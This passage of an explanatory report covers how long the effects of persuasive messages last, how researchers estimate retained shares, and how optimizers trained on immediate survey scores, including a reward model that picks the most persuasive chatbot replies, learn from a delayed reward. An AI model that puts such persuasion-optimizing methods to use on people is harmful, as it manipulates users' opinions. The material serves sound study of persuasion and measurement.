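# How long persuasion lasts, and the problem of learning from a delayed reward

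## What counts as persuasion, and what counts as a reward

Persuasion is an attempt to change what other people think or do by giving them a message, such as a leaflet, a video, a talk on the doorstep or a conversation with a chatbot. Social scientists who study it mostly measure one narrow part of it, how much the message changes people's stated opinion on a question, and they usually measure this immediately. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) describes the standard survey experiment as one in which researchers collect background information, deliver the message and record the outcome within a few minutes. The shift people report may be a real change of mind or, as Coppock points out, a temporary rise in the chance that they pick one answer over another. Researchers cannot distinguish between the two with a single survey.

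How long the shift lasts matters in practice as well as to science, because people use these measurements to improve their messages. Software can do this too, by trying out messages and favouring the ones that score well. The software's learning depends on what the score measures, and a score taken in the first few minutes doesn't measure what happens to the shift over the following month.

Persuasion can change people's stated opinions or their actions, and effects on attitudes may carry over poorly to behaviour. Partly for that reason, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that measured both, and it found that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour. Research on how long persuasion lasts, however, deals mainly with attitudes, measured on rating scales.

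In an invented example, a town is considering a plan to close its centre to cars, and an AI system talks with residents for a few minutes in favour of the plan. Right afterwards, their support is 10 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than it would have been without the conversation. A month later the gap is 3 points. The initial 10-point effect is realistic, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that earlier studies of AI persuasion found effects on attitudes of 10 points or more.

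### How the experiment works

Medical researchers use the same method to test drugs. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a large recent example, reports three experiments in the United Kingdom in which adults talked with large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots.

Participants first rate a policy from 0 to 100, before anyone tries to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues asked three questions about each policy. For Britain's target of cutting its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, for example, they asked how strongly people supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They reversed the scoring of the second question so that 100 always meant full agreement with the policy. Wording one question against the policy helps guard against participants who drag every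 slider to the same end.

A computer then randomly assigns each participant either to receive the persuasive message or to join the *control group*, which does not receive it. Since only chance separates the groups, they resemble each other on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else that might affect the outcome. In the first of the three British experiments, 75 percent of participants had a political conversation with an AI model, 5 percent read a fixed persuasive text and 20 percent served as controls. Most of the controls also chatted with an AI model, but about something harmless; in the later experiments the topics included cats, dogs and working from home. These controls had the same experience of talking to a machine, except for the persuasion.

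After the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average in the British experiments, all participants answer the same questions again. The *immediate effect* is the difference in average attitude between treated and control participants at this second rating. To measure how much of that effect remains, researchers ask the same people again in a *follow-up* survey days, weeks or months later.

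For the town, the average ratings might look like this:

| | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who discussed the plan | 50 | 61 | 56 |
| Residents who discussed something else | 50 | 51 | 53 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The bottom row is the one that counts, because the controls changed too. Residents who discussed the plan rose by 11 points on the day, but the controls rose by 1 without hearing any argument, perhaps because the first set of questions had made them think. By the end of the month the controls had risen to 53, as they might if the local newspaper had printed some favorable articles. Anyone who looked only at the treated residents would see a gain of 6 points over the month and credit the conversation with twice its actual effect.

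The *retained share* is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect among the same people: here 3 divided by 10, or 30 percent. The 3 points are the *lasting part* of the effect and the other 7 are the *transient part*. Both terms need a date attached, since a follow-up after a week would probably have put more of the 10 points in the lasting part, and a follow-up after a year might have put none there. (Shrinkage is the usual result, though its speed varies a good deal.)

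The words "among the same people" matter because of *attrition*, the loss of participants between the first survey and the follow-up. Suppose only half of the residents answer the follow-up, and the immediate effect in that half was 6 points, compared with 10 among all the residents. If the effect at follow-up is 3 points, half of the change has lasted, but dividing by 10 would give 30%.

A *half-life* describes the speed of the same loss. It is the time an effect takes to fall to half its size, if it decays at a constant rate. Under that assumption, the effect after *t* days is 10 × ½^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life in days. A fall from 10 to 3 in 30 days gives a half-life of about 17 days. Two measurements aren't enough to test the assumption, because the town's effect might instead have dropped to 3 within a week and stayed there.

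### Reading the numbers

A *percentage point* is one step on a scale from 0 to 100. If support goes from 50 to 60, it has risen by 10 percentage points but by 20 percent. An effect of 10 points is an average, so it could mean that every resident moved by 10 points, or that one resident in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

Not every study uses a scale of 0 to 100, so researchers often convert effects into *standard deviations*. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. If residents' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the immediate effect of 10 points is 0.4 standard deviations and the later effect of 3 points is 0.12. Researchers can convert results from a seven-step scale in the same way, which lets readers compare the two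 studies.

Any experiment covers only a sample of people, and another sample would have given a somewhat different result. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect.

In a real counterpart to the invented case, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of one set of conversations with GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. The immediate effect was 8.80 points (interval 8.03 to 9.57). One month later, the effect on the same participants was 3.17 points (interval 2.14 to 4.19), or 36 percent of the original. The second interval is wider even though the effect is smaller, so the margin of error rises from about 9 percent of the effect to about a third. Attrition does not explain this, since both estimates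 come from people who answered both surveys. A likelier reason is that people's opinions had moved in all directions over the month, which makes a small difference between groups harder to detect. The later number therefore tends to be both smaller and less certain, which makes it harder to learn from.

### How a result becomes a reward

An *optimizer* is any process that changes messages, or the model that writes them, to raise a measured score, called the *reward*. Neither requires a computer. If the town's campaign office tried five leaflets, surveyed the readers of each and reprinted the one with the largest effect, the office would be an optimizer and the survey result would be its reward.

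*Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that automates this kind of trial and error. Sutton (1992), in *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as learning which action to take in which situation to maximize a single number, the reward. The learner isn't told the right action and has to discover by trying which actions bring the most reward. For the AI system in the town, the actions are its replies. In each round of training, the system talks to many residents, who rate the plan before and after the conversation, and a training procedure adjusts the model so that replies that came before large rises in support become more likely in later conversations.

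The effect of 10 points is a difference between two group averages. A single conversation shows only one resident's change, say from 40 to 65 or from 70 to 68, and nobody can observe what that resident would have answered without the conversation. Each reward is therefore a very rough signal, and the optimizer must average over many people to get a usable one.

Asking people is slow and costs money, so developers often replace most of the asking with a *reward model*, which is trained to predict the reward. The technique became widespread as a way of making chatbots more helpful. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the reward model as a model of human preferences. It estimates which answers people would like, and training then favours those answers. A reward model for persuasion instead estimates how much an answer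 will persuade the person who reads it, and people may not like the answers that persuade them.

Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model of this second sort from 56,283 conversations. At each turn, it scored several candidate replies by their predicted persuasive impact at the end of the conversation, and the participant received the highest-scoring one. Among open-source models (those that anyone can download and modify), this selection added 2.32 points to an average immediate effect of 7.3. In the town example, the researchers trained their reward model to predict the 10 but not the 3.

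### One conversation, two rewards

The town's optimizer receives a reward of 10 for a conversation if the reward is based on a survey that day, but 3 for the same conversation if it is based on the one-month follow-up. The survey date is therefore as much a part of the reward's definition as the wording of the questions.

The date on which persuasion is measured changes what an optimizer learns only if some kinds of message keep a larger share of their effect than others. An optimizer only compares scores, so if every score shrank to 30 percent, the best conversation today would still be the best next month. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether some kinds of message do keep more of their effect.

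The later reward is difficult to learn from because it is a *delayed reward*, one that can be observed only long after the action that earned it. Sutton names trial and error and delayed reward as the two most important features that distinguish reinforcement learning. He traces the handling of delayed reward back to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. A good move early in a game of checkers may bring no visible gain until the game is won, and by then the player has made many other moves.

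*Credit assignment* is the task of working out which earlier action caused a later result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that feedback on most real decisions comes late, is noisy and carries little information about its causes, so a learner struggles to tell good decisions from good luck. Language models have this problem even when the reward comes promptly. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods proposed for the problem, Zhang (2026) notes that some common training methods give every word-piece in a response the same credit for the final score. Zhang calls this crude, though workable for short responses.

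Suppose the AI system sent each resident seven replies. The immediate effect of 10 points is the combined effect of all seven, and dividing it equally would reward the opening greeting as much as the argument that changed somebody's mind. Assigning credit for the later effect is harder, because the residents have also read the newspaper and argued with their neighbours in the intervening month. Comparing them with the control group removes those influences from the average, but it cannot identify which reply produced the remaining 3 points, and that reply may not be the one that produced most of the 10.

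A developer can avoid the wait by using an early measurement in place of the later outcome and hoping that the first tracks the second. An early measurement used this way is called a *surrogate*. It differs from a reward model, which predicts a measurement, but a developer can easily end up relying on both. If the town wants lasting support but trains its system on predicted support at the end of the chat, the prediction stands in for the early measurement (the 10), which stands in for the later one (the 3).

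The remaining questions are how much of a measured change in attitude remains weeks or months later, and what happens to an optimizer that receives only the initial measurement as its reward.

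## How researchers measure what remains of an attitude change

In the invented town, the retained share was 3 divided by 10. With real data, researchers calculate it in two main ways. They either compare the treated group with the controls or compare each participant's earlier and later changes. The two methods can give very different answers for the same experiment.

### Dividing the later effect by the immediate one

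The group comparison is the more direct method. Let *Y*₁ be a participant's rating right after the message and *Y*₂ the same participant's rating at follow-up. Among people who answered both surveys,

retained share = (treated average of *Y*₂ − control average of *Y*₂) ÷ (treated average of *Y*₁ − control average of *Y*₁).

For the town this is (56 − 53) ÷ (61 − 51), or 30 percent. Coppock used this ratio to compare 18 survey experiments.

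Economists would recognise the fraction as an *instrumental-variable* estimate, a tool for cases where two quantities are linked for more than one reason. Residents who like the plan right after the conversation will tend to like it a month later whatever the AI system told them, because many of them liked it all along. To isolate the part of the link that runs through the conversation, economists look for an *instrument*, something that shifts the earlier quantity and has no connection with the other reasons. Random assignment is ideal, since a computer's random draw has nothing to do with a resident's previous views or with how carelessly the resident moves a slider. If *Z* is 1 for treated participants and 0 for controls, the estimate is

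retained share = Cov(*Z*, *Y*₂) ÷ Cov(*Z*, *Y*₁),

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities move together. With one treated group and one control group, this works out to exactly the fraction above.

The ratio describes the average effect, and individuals can differ from it a good deal. Suppose half of the residents moved by 16 points and kept 4 of them, while the other half moved by 4 and kept 2. The average effect falls from 10 to 3, so the ratio is 30 percent, yet the average resident kept 37.5 percent of his or her own change. The ratio is lower because people who moved further count for more in it. *LATE for History* (2021), which is about measuring how much of a past condition survives today, reaches the same conclusion about places. When persistence varies between them, the instrumental-variable estimate generally differs from the average persistence. Coppock gives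 an extreme case in which half of the participants respond only immediately and the other half only at follow-up. The ratio is then 100 percent, though nobody's change lasted. Researchers can't rule this out, because they never observe the same person both with and without the message.

### Small effects and wide intervals

The retained share is less precise when the immediate gap is small, because the share is calculated by dividing by that gap. Suppose the town's surveys measure each gap with a standard error of 1 point. (The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.) If the immediate gap is 10 points, the later gap is 3, and their errors are independent, the retained share is 30 percent with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the gaps are 2 and 0.6 points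 instead, the share is still 30 percent, but its standard error is about 52 percentage points. Even that figure understates the uncertainty, because the estimated immediate gap can fall near zero, which makes the ratio extremely large in either the positive or negative direction.

Coppock ran into this problem with an experiment that made people think of themselves as Americans or as members of an ethnic group before asking them about taxes for education. The retained share was 0.99 with a standard error of 1.14, which is consistent with complete persistence, complete disappearance and many other outcomes. He calculated his standard errors with the *bootstrap*, in which a computer repeatedly draws random samples from the actual participants, recalculates the ratio for each sample and measures how much the ratios vary. He had to discard the most extreme 1 percent of these ratios so that a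 few outliers would not dominate the calculation.

For the same reason, he chose seven of his experiments partly for the large and precise immediate effects in the originals. He then ran them again with new participants. This matters because a researcher who picks the messages with the largest immediate effects in his own data will pick some whose effects were large by chance. Those effects will usually look smaller when measured again, even if the persuasion hasn't faded.

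Other researchers skip the ratio and check only whether the effect at follow-up is *statistically significant*, that is, larger than chance alone would readily produce. If it isn't, they conclude that the effect did not persist. Coppock objects to this, and a 2003 experiment by Druckman and Nelson shows why. Their message raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and ten days later the effect was 0.41. Only about half of the participants had come back, so 0.41 was not significantly different from either zero or 0.71. The data are compatible with an effect that vanished and with one that never shrank, and the best single estimate is that 58 percent of it remained.

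In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people again five to ten months after a text conversation. Human persuaders had moved attitudes by 7.3 points immediately, but the estimated effect at follow-up was 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9. The researchers rightly describe the later effect as no longer detectable, since the interval includes zero but also effects up to about a quarter of the original.

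The opposite mistake is to read "no significant decay" as "no decay". *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment on willingness to accept that one might be wrong. After 14 days, the retained share was 1.02. The study tested the difference between the two surveys directly and found practically none. But the interval around that difference extends to 0.091 in either direction, and the effect was 0.187, so a loss of nearly half would also fit the data.

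### Following each person's change

Effects at follow-up are usually small and the samples have shrunk, so the ratio is often too imprecise to be very useful. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues wanted a more statistically powerful test. They had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American presidential election, and surveyed the participants again more than a month later. They reasoned that participants whose attitudes did not change during the conversation have no change to retain, and only add noise to a comparison of the groups. So they tested whether participants who changed more during the conversation were also further from their starting point at the follow-up.

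With *Y*₀ for the rating before the conversation, they fitted the equation

*Y*₂ − *Y*₀ = *a* + *b*(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) + *cY*₀ + error

to all returning participants together, and read the coefficient *b* as the retained share. If every change lasts in full, *b* is 1. If the changes disappear completely, *b* should be 0. For the choice between Harris and Trump it was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44), and *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, passed this on as roughly one-third of the effect persisting.

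Lin and colleagues supported the method by simulating 1,000 experiments in each of 400 settings. The settings differed in the number of participants, the size of the immediate effect, how much people varied and how much of the effect lasted. Comparing the groups at follow-up gave a significant effect in 163 settings, or 41 percent. The regression gave a significant *b* in 339, or 85 percent, and on average *b* matched the true retained share.

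However, the *immediate* effect was significant in only 333 settings. Since the method detected persistence more often than the effect itself could be detected, it must be using something other than the difference between the groups. Its equation doesn't include the treatment a person received, so the coefficient reflects individual changes, whatever caused them. This does no harm in the simulated data, where the conversation causes every change between *Y*₀ and *Y*₁, because Lin and colleagues added random noise to the follow-up ratings but not to the first two. Real people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, so some of the change between their first two ratings would be noise.

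### What the regression finds when nothing has happened

Suppose a group of people has completely stable attitudes, with a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). Each time they answer, random noise with a variance of 0.1 shifts their ratings slightly. Nobody persuades them of anything. The retained share is meaningless here because there was no effect to retain, and a good method should find no effect.

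To see what the regression finds, move *Y*₀ to the right-hand side of the equation:

*Y*₂ = *a* + *bY*₁ + (1 − *b* + *c*)*Y*₀ + error.

So *b* is the weight on *Y*₁ when the first two ratings are used to predict the last. The first two measure the same attitude equally well, so they get the same weight. Each has a variance of 1.1, and any two of the three ratings have a covariance of 1. The best weight therefore satisfies 1.1*b* + 1*b* = 1, so *b* = 1/2.1, or about 0.48. This estimate implies that almost half of the effect has lasted when there was no effect, and with enough participants its margin of error is very small.

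The reason is that the first rating is a little off. A person who happened to answer too low at the start will seem to have risen at both later surveys. Lin and colleagues knew that two changes measured from a common starting point can be related artificially, and they included *Y*₀ in the equation to prevent it. In this example the precaution only brings the coefficient down from 0.50 to 0.48. (Their supplement describes the real results as similar without it. For candidate preference it prints 0.72, but the number and its interval are identical to those of a different analysis higher up the same page, so this is probably a copying error.)

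The observed coefficient of 0.34, though lower than 0.48, is also not evidence that any of the change lasted. Suppose the conversation also shifts people's attitudes, up for some and down for others, with a variance of 0.076, and that this shift has disappeared completely by the follow-up. The coefficient would then be 0.34 even though none of the change lasted.

When there is a real effect, the coefficient barely responds to how much of it remains. Let half of the people receive a message that raises all of their attitudes by 0.4, about the size of the town's effect in standard deviations, and keep the noise as before:

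| Immediate effect | True retained share | Coefficient *b* |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undefined | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.57 |

A researcher who obtained 0.45 would hardly guess that the possibilities ran from nothing to everything. With smaller effects the range is narrower still.

Lin and colleagues concede that their analysis is correlational, but argue that outside influences are unlikely to have distorted it because only about eight minutes passed between the first two ratings. That is a fair reply to the worry that something else happened to people in the meantime, but noise in the answers can distort the analysis however short the gap is. Lin and colleagues also present a *mediation analysis*, which multiplies the effect of the conversation on the immediate rating by the link from the immediate rating to the later one. That link is the same *b*,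 so it has the same problem.

Their supplement also compares the two groups directly. At follow-up, the difference in candidate preference between them was 26 percent of the original effect and was not significantly different from zero. Lin and colleagues regard this as agreeing with their 34 percent, and the two numbers are close. The two methods agree less well on other questions in the same survey. The regression puts the share of the effect that lasted at 0.50 for stated intention to vote for Harris and 0.63 for Trump. In the direct comparison, the effect on intended votes for Harris barely fell, from 3.06 percentage points to 2.97, while the effect on votes for Trump fell from 2.22 to 0.04. These comparisons are rough, because the earlier figures include people who did not return for the follow-up, and the margin of error on the 0.04 is more than 2.5 points. The data are too thin to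 prove the regression wrong, or to support its interval of 0.47 to 0.78 for the share of the Trump effect that lasted.

Other researchers have taken up the method. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), including Lin, showed Nigerian users of X a video in which celebrities asked people to stop posting ethnic hatred. Hate posts fell by 2.5 percent (*p* = 0.032), so the standard error is nearly half the size of the effect. Yet the regression estimated that 75.1 percent of the effect persisted over the next four months, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Dividing the later difference between the groups by the initial one would give a standard error of tens of points. The regression probably measured habit, the tendency of people who posted more hate than their past would predict to keep doing so. Jahani and colleagues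 can call this the persistence of the campaign's effect only if they assume that changes caused by the video last exactly as long as changes with any other cause.

Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed the election study, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, wrote in the published reports that the simulation-based modelling was more advanced than they were comfortable fully evaluating. They suggested that a statistical specialist look at it.

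One fix is to use random assignment as an instrument for the immediate change, which removes the noise because the noise is unrelated to assignment. But the resulting estimate is just the ratio again, with the same wide interval, because the regression's extra power comes from variation that the experiment did not cause.

### People who do not come back

The ratio has its own weakness, because attrition can distort it. Suppose nothing remains of the town's effect after a month, so both groups would average 53 if everyone answered. But the conversation has annoyed some people, and the tenth of the treated residents who like the plan least, whose ratings average 26, ignore the second survey. The remaining treated residents average 56, so the follow-up shows a 3-point effect that does not exist.

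To deal with this, Coppock assumes that the message a person receives does not affect whether that person answers the follow-up. If so, the people who return are still randomly divided, and the ratio is valid for them, though researchers learn nothing from it about the rest. They can partly check the assumption by comparing return rates. Lin and colleagues, who lost 16 percent of their participants, found no significant difference in return rates between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups, and most of the more than 20 background characteristics they compared were well balanced. Equal return rates support the assumption but don't prove it, since one conversation might drive away its opponents and the other an equal number of its supporters.

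People can also drop out before researchers first measure the effect. When a referee asked about this, Lin and colleagues replied that 2,306 of the 2,457 people who answered the opening questions had finished the study, and that the completion rate again did not differ significantly between the groups. They could not tell when the others had dropped out, because their software did not save unfinished conversations.

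*Reweighting* gives more influence to returning participants who resemble the missing ones. If 80 percent of older residents answer the follow-up but only 40 percent of younger ones, each younger resident who answers counts twice as much as an older one. This corrects for differences in age and anything else the researchers recorded, but not for unrecorded differences, such as how annoyed participants were with chatbots.

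Researchers use *bounds* to work out how far the missing people could have biased the estimate. Suppose 90 percent of the control group returns and 81 percent of the treated group. The researchers remove the tenth of returning controls with the most favourable attitudes and recalculate the effect, then put them back and do the same with the least favourable tenth. If the conversation can only discourage people from returning, the effect among those who would have returned either way lies between the two results, apart from sampling error. The gap between the bounds can be uncomfortably wide when the effect is only a few points.

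Lin and colleagues used a simpler check. When they assumed that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original opinion, the coefficient fell from 0.34 to 0.25. They call this assumption very conservative, but it isn't the worst case, because some of the missing people may have ended up further from the chatbot's position than they began. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues got 2,782 of 4,055 people to return. Return rates were similar whether people had talked to an AI or a human, and the AI's remaining advantage held up under reweighting and bounding.

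### Politeness, memory and the news

People who have just read an argument can often guess what the researchers hope to see and may answer accordingly, so some of the immediate effect may not be persuasion. Coppock mentions these *demand effects* as one possible reason why effects fade, since the pressure to answer this way is greatest right after the message.

A separate follow-up survey should reduce the pressure. In Coppock's experiments it came about ten days later and contained only the outcome questions. He left out experiments about invented election candidates, because he would have had to describe the candidates again and so repeat the treatment. Participants might still remember what the researchers seemed to want, or remember their own earlier answers and stick to them. In some studies Coppock therefore randomly varied whether the answer options ran across or down the page, and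 in one he gave half of the sample an extra newspaper article to guard against the first kind of memory. Neither made much difference.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please can't easily explain effects that last for months. That seems right for the part of an effect that lasts, but either may still explain some of the part that fades. If 4 of the town's 10 points were politeness that had worn off by the follow-up, then the conversation changed opinions by 6 points and half of that change lasted. An optimizer rewarded with the immediate rating would get credit for all 10 points, whether or not some of them were politeness.

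The control group corrects for outside events if they affect both groups equally, but often they don't. In the town, the gap between the groups narrowed by 7 points over the month because treated residents fell back by 5 and controls moved up by 2. Perhaps the controls read in the newspaper what the treated residents had already heard from the AI system. If so, the measured effect shrank by those 2 points without anyone forgetting or rejecting what the conversation had taught them, and more of the effect would have remained in a month without newspapers.

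Researchers can cause such an event themselves. Lin and colleagues explained the experiment to their participants before election day, for ethical reasons, to avoid influencing real votes. An explanation given before a follow-up survey may undo part of the effect the survey is meant to measure.

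## How fast the effects of messages and human conversations fade

In the invented town, 30 percent of the effect was left after a month. The effects of real messages can fade faster or slower than that. Some television advertising has no measurable effect after a week, while some newspaper articles keep about half of their effect for a month, and one kind of doorstep conversation still has an effect after three months. But some of this variation arises because the studies asked people different things and first measured the effects at different times.

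### Television advertising

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers decide at random when and how heavily it would advertise in different parts of the state. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiment, which used about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The researchers randomized the starting week in 18 media markets (areas that receive the same local stations), so markets where the advertisements had not yet started served as controls. A tracking poll interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day.

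*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary of the experiment by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, reports that Perry gained an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the television advertisements ran. In the following week the effect was −0.17 points, or effectively zero. The radio advertisements had no significant effect. The daily poll reached different voters each time, so dividing −0.17 by 4.73 doesn't strictly give a retained share, but it also means attrition can't explain the drop. The researchers also recontacted voters about a month after the campaign, shortly before the March primary, and found no remaining effect.

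Weekly figures can't show whether the effect lasted for one day or six. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, looked for the daily pattern in about 12,000 telephone interviews from the last two months of the 2000 presidential campaign. They matched each interview with the advertisements that had aired in that person's media market over the previous 42 days. Per viewing, an advertisement from the day of the interview had 38 times as much influence on candidate preference as one from the preceding six weeks.

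Campaigns chose where to run these advertisements rather than assigning them at random, and they knock on doors in many of the same places. Hill and colleagues adjusted for this and for each week's news, and they found no effect among the 7 percent of people who said they never watched television news. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than random assignment would have provided.

Hill and colleagues' estimate of the half-life depends heavily on the curve they fit. It is 11 days with a curve that falls by the same proportion every day, and 2 days with a *power curve*, which drops steeply and then flattens out. The flattening curves fit the data slightly better, and the researchers give about four days as their overall figure. The curves differ much less at the end of the 42 days, when 5 to 10 percent of an advertisement's effect remains. A constant half-life of four days would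 have left less than 0.1 percent, so extrapolating from the first week at that rate would miss nearly all of the remaining effect.

Hill and colleagues then applied the same method to the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House, using a survey of 3,002 people. The effect's half-life was only one to two days, and they could detect nothing after about five days. Few candidates had advertised much in the early weeks, though, so a small lasting effect would have been hard to detect. The immediate effect was much larger in these races. When voters saw one candidate's advertisements twice a day and the opponent's once, that candidate gained about 2.5 points that day, compared with 0.5 points in the presidential race.

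If the advertising continues for six weeks and its effect is measured on election day, the surviving effects add up to 2.6 points in the lower races and 2.9 in the presidential race. Both totals have a margin of error of more than 2 points, so they are best regarded as equal. The presidential advertisements began with a fifth of the effect of those in the lower races, but caught up because more of their effect accumulated.

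An effect that lasts a day can still matter if people vote the next morning. Hill and colleagues tested this with county results from the 2000 election and found that, per viewing, advertisements aired the day before the election had about 28 times as much influence on votes as those aired in the previous 42 days.

### Nine ways to change a test score

Some effects disappear within days even in a controlled experiment. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) measured such effects with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort faces and words. People who sort faster when White faces are paired with good words and Black faces with bad ones than when the pairings are reversed get a score that indicates a preference for White people. This score is quite different from a stated opinion, and the participants' stated racial preferences didn't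 change even at first.

An earlier comparison found nine interventions that lowered the score. The most effective was a story in which the reader is assaulted by a White man and rescued by a Black man. When Lai and colleagues retested the interventions with more than 6,300 participants, all nine lowered the score immediately, but none had a detectable effect at a second session several hours to several days later.

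One of the nine interventions was a sham, yet it lowered the score too, so some of the others may also have lowered it without changing anyone's preferences. Participants given the rescue story were told to keep it in mind during the test, but only in the first session. The smaller of the two experiments, with 1,021 students, had only a 31 percent chance of detecting an effect of any one intervention at the second session, even if that effect was as large as the average immediate effect in earlier research. The conclusion therefore rests mostly on the larger one, which had 5,295 participants.

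*Stability and Change in Implicit Bias* (2019) reanalyzes that second experiment. The average score on each campus returned to its earlier level, but individual scores did not. So an intervention's average effect can disappear even though participants have not all returned to where they started.

### Party positions

A *party cue* is information about where a party stands on an issue, and it can quickly change people's survey answers. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt (2021) told American adults what Donald Trump and Barack Obama thought about five policies, including an audit of the Federal Reserve and a sales tax on online purchases. Opinions moved about half a point on a seven-point scale towards the position of the preferred party's leader. Among the 773 people who completed both surveys, an estimated 48 percent of this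 shift remained three days later, with an interval from 10 to 84 percent.

To check whether people were just repeating their first answers, Tappin and Hewitt left the opinion questions out of the first survey for a random part of the sample. These people had no earlier answers to repeat, yet three days later the cue affected them at least as much as it affected everyone else. Of the 92 people who dropped out after the cues, 63 had received no cue on foreign aid and only 29 had received one. Excluding foreign aid did not substantially change the results.

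Tappin and Hewitt knew of only one earlier party-cue experiment with a follow-up, Coppock's, in which the effect was gone after ten days. The two results would be consistent if party cues generally fade between the third day and the tenth. But Coppock's immediate effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, much smaller than theirs, and his cues came without photographs and involved John McCain instead of Trump, so his message may simply have been weaker.

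Showing people a single cue or article is also unrealistic, because people who like a partisan news channel watch it again and again. A short partisan article or clip can still have some effect a week later, but it is hard to test whether the effects of repeated exposure build up. Suppose one clip moves opinion by 0.1 standard deviations and a second clip a week later adds another 0.05. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first effect, researchers need about 3,100 people, divided between a treated group and a control group. To detect the second, they must compare people who saw two clips with people who saw one. Because this effect is half as large, they need four times as many people, about 12,500, all of whom have to come back for the second week. Hill and colleagues could add up the effects of six weeks of advertising only because they assumed a formula for how the daily effects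 combine.

### Newspaper opinion articles

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested whole opinion articles from newspapers and magazines. They recruited about 3,570 people on the paid-task website Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to read one of five articles or nothing. All five articles argued for libertarian positions. One, by Senator Rand Paul, called for a flat income tax, and another argued that passengers, not taxpayers, should pay for Amtrak, the US passenger railway. People spent two to four minutes reading.

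The articles moved opinion on their subjects by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. Coppock and colleagues surveyed the participants again after 10 days, when 84 percent responded, and after 30 days, when 69 percent did. About half of the effect remained at the first follow-up. It had hardly changed by the second, which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to shrink further. If the effect had halved every 10 days, only an eighth would have remained after 30.

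Hill and colleagues saw the same flattening in presidential advertising, but at a much lower level. For these articles, a survey after 10 days gave nearly the same result as one after 30, which is useful to know when scheduling a follow-up.

The researchers also gave the same articles, except one on climate change, to 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics, financiers and other professionals. The immediate effects were smaller in this group, and only about 62 percent answered the follow-up. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank whose scholars had written most of the articles. Cato paid the participants but had agreed that the results could be published whatever they were.

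The effects of factual corrections can last for a similar period. In *Do Corrective Effects Last?*, Carnahan, Bergan and Lee (2021) corrected false beliefs about immigration in the United States and could still detect the improvement up to four weeks after the first message. Repeating the correction made the improvement last longer. They measured the accuracy of people's beliefs, but people can accept a corrected figure about immigration without changing their minds about how much immigration there should be.

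### Volunteer phone calls

The largest reported figure for the share of an effect that remained comes from Barack Obama's re-election campaign. Volunteers in 19 states tried about 345,000 phone numbers in January and February 2012, according to Nickerson's *Persuasion and Persistence*. They reached 54,649 people and talked about Obama's plans for the middle class with those who weren't already certain how to vote. Two to five days later, a separate polling firm called both the treatment and control groups and completed 18,554 interviews.

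Among people who chose either Obama or Mitt Romney, support for Obama was about 2 percentage points higher in the treatment group. Only 38 percent of that group had actually spoken with a volunteer, so Nickerson divided by 0.38 to estimate that a completed call raised support by 5.3 points. An automated telephone survey six to ten weeks after the calls reached 2,575 of the same people. Among those who answered again, the effect was 6.1 points in the first survey and 5.0 points in the second. Nickerson estimates that 81 percent of the effect remained, with a standard error of 31 percentage points.

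He calls this share highly significant, but the data don't support that. The share is the later effect divided by the earlier one, so it is zero if the later effect is zero, and a later effect of 5.0 points with a standard error of 4.3 is compatible with zero. The earlier effect among these people, 6.1 points with a standard error of 4.2, is also compatible with zero, and dividing by such an uncertain number makes the share less precise than its standard error suggests.

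A third survey, 12 to 16 weeks after the calls, found an effect of −1.2 points. Nickerson concludes that the persuasion had worn off, and it may well have, but the standard error was 4.1 points, so an effect of 5 points would also fit the data. The experiment gives decent evidence that volunteers can change minds for several days, but little about what happened after that.

### Deep canvassing

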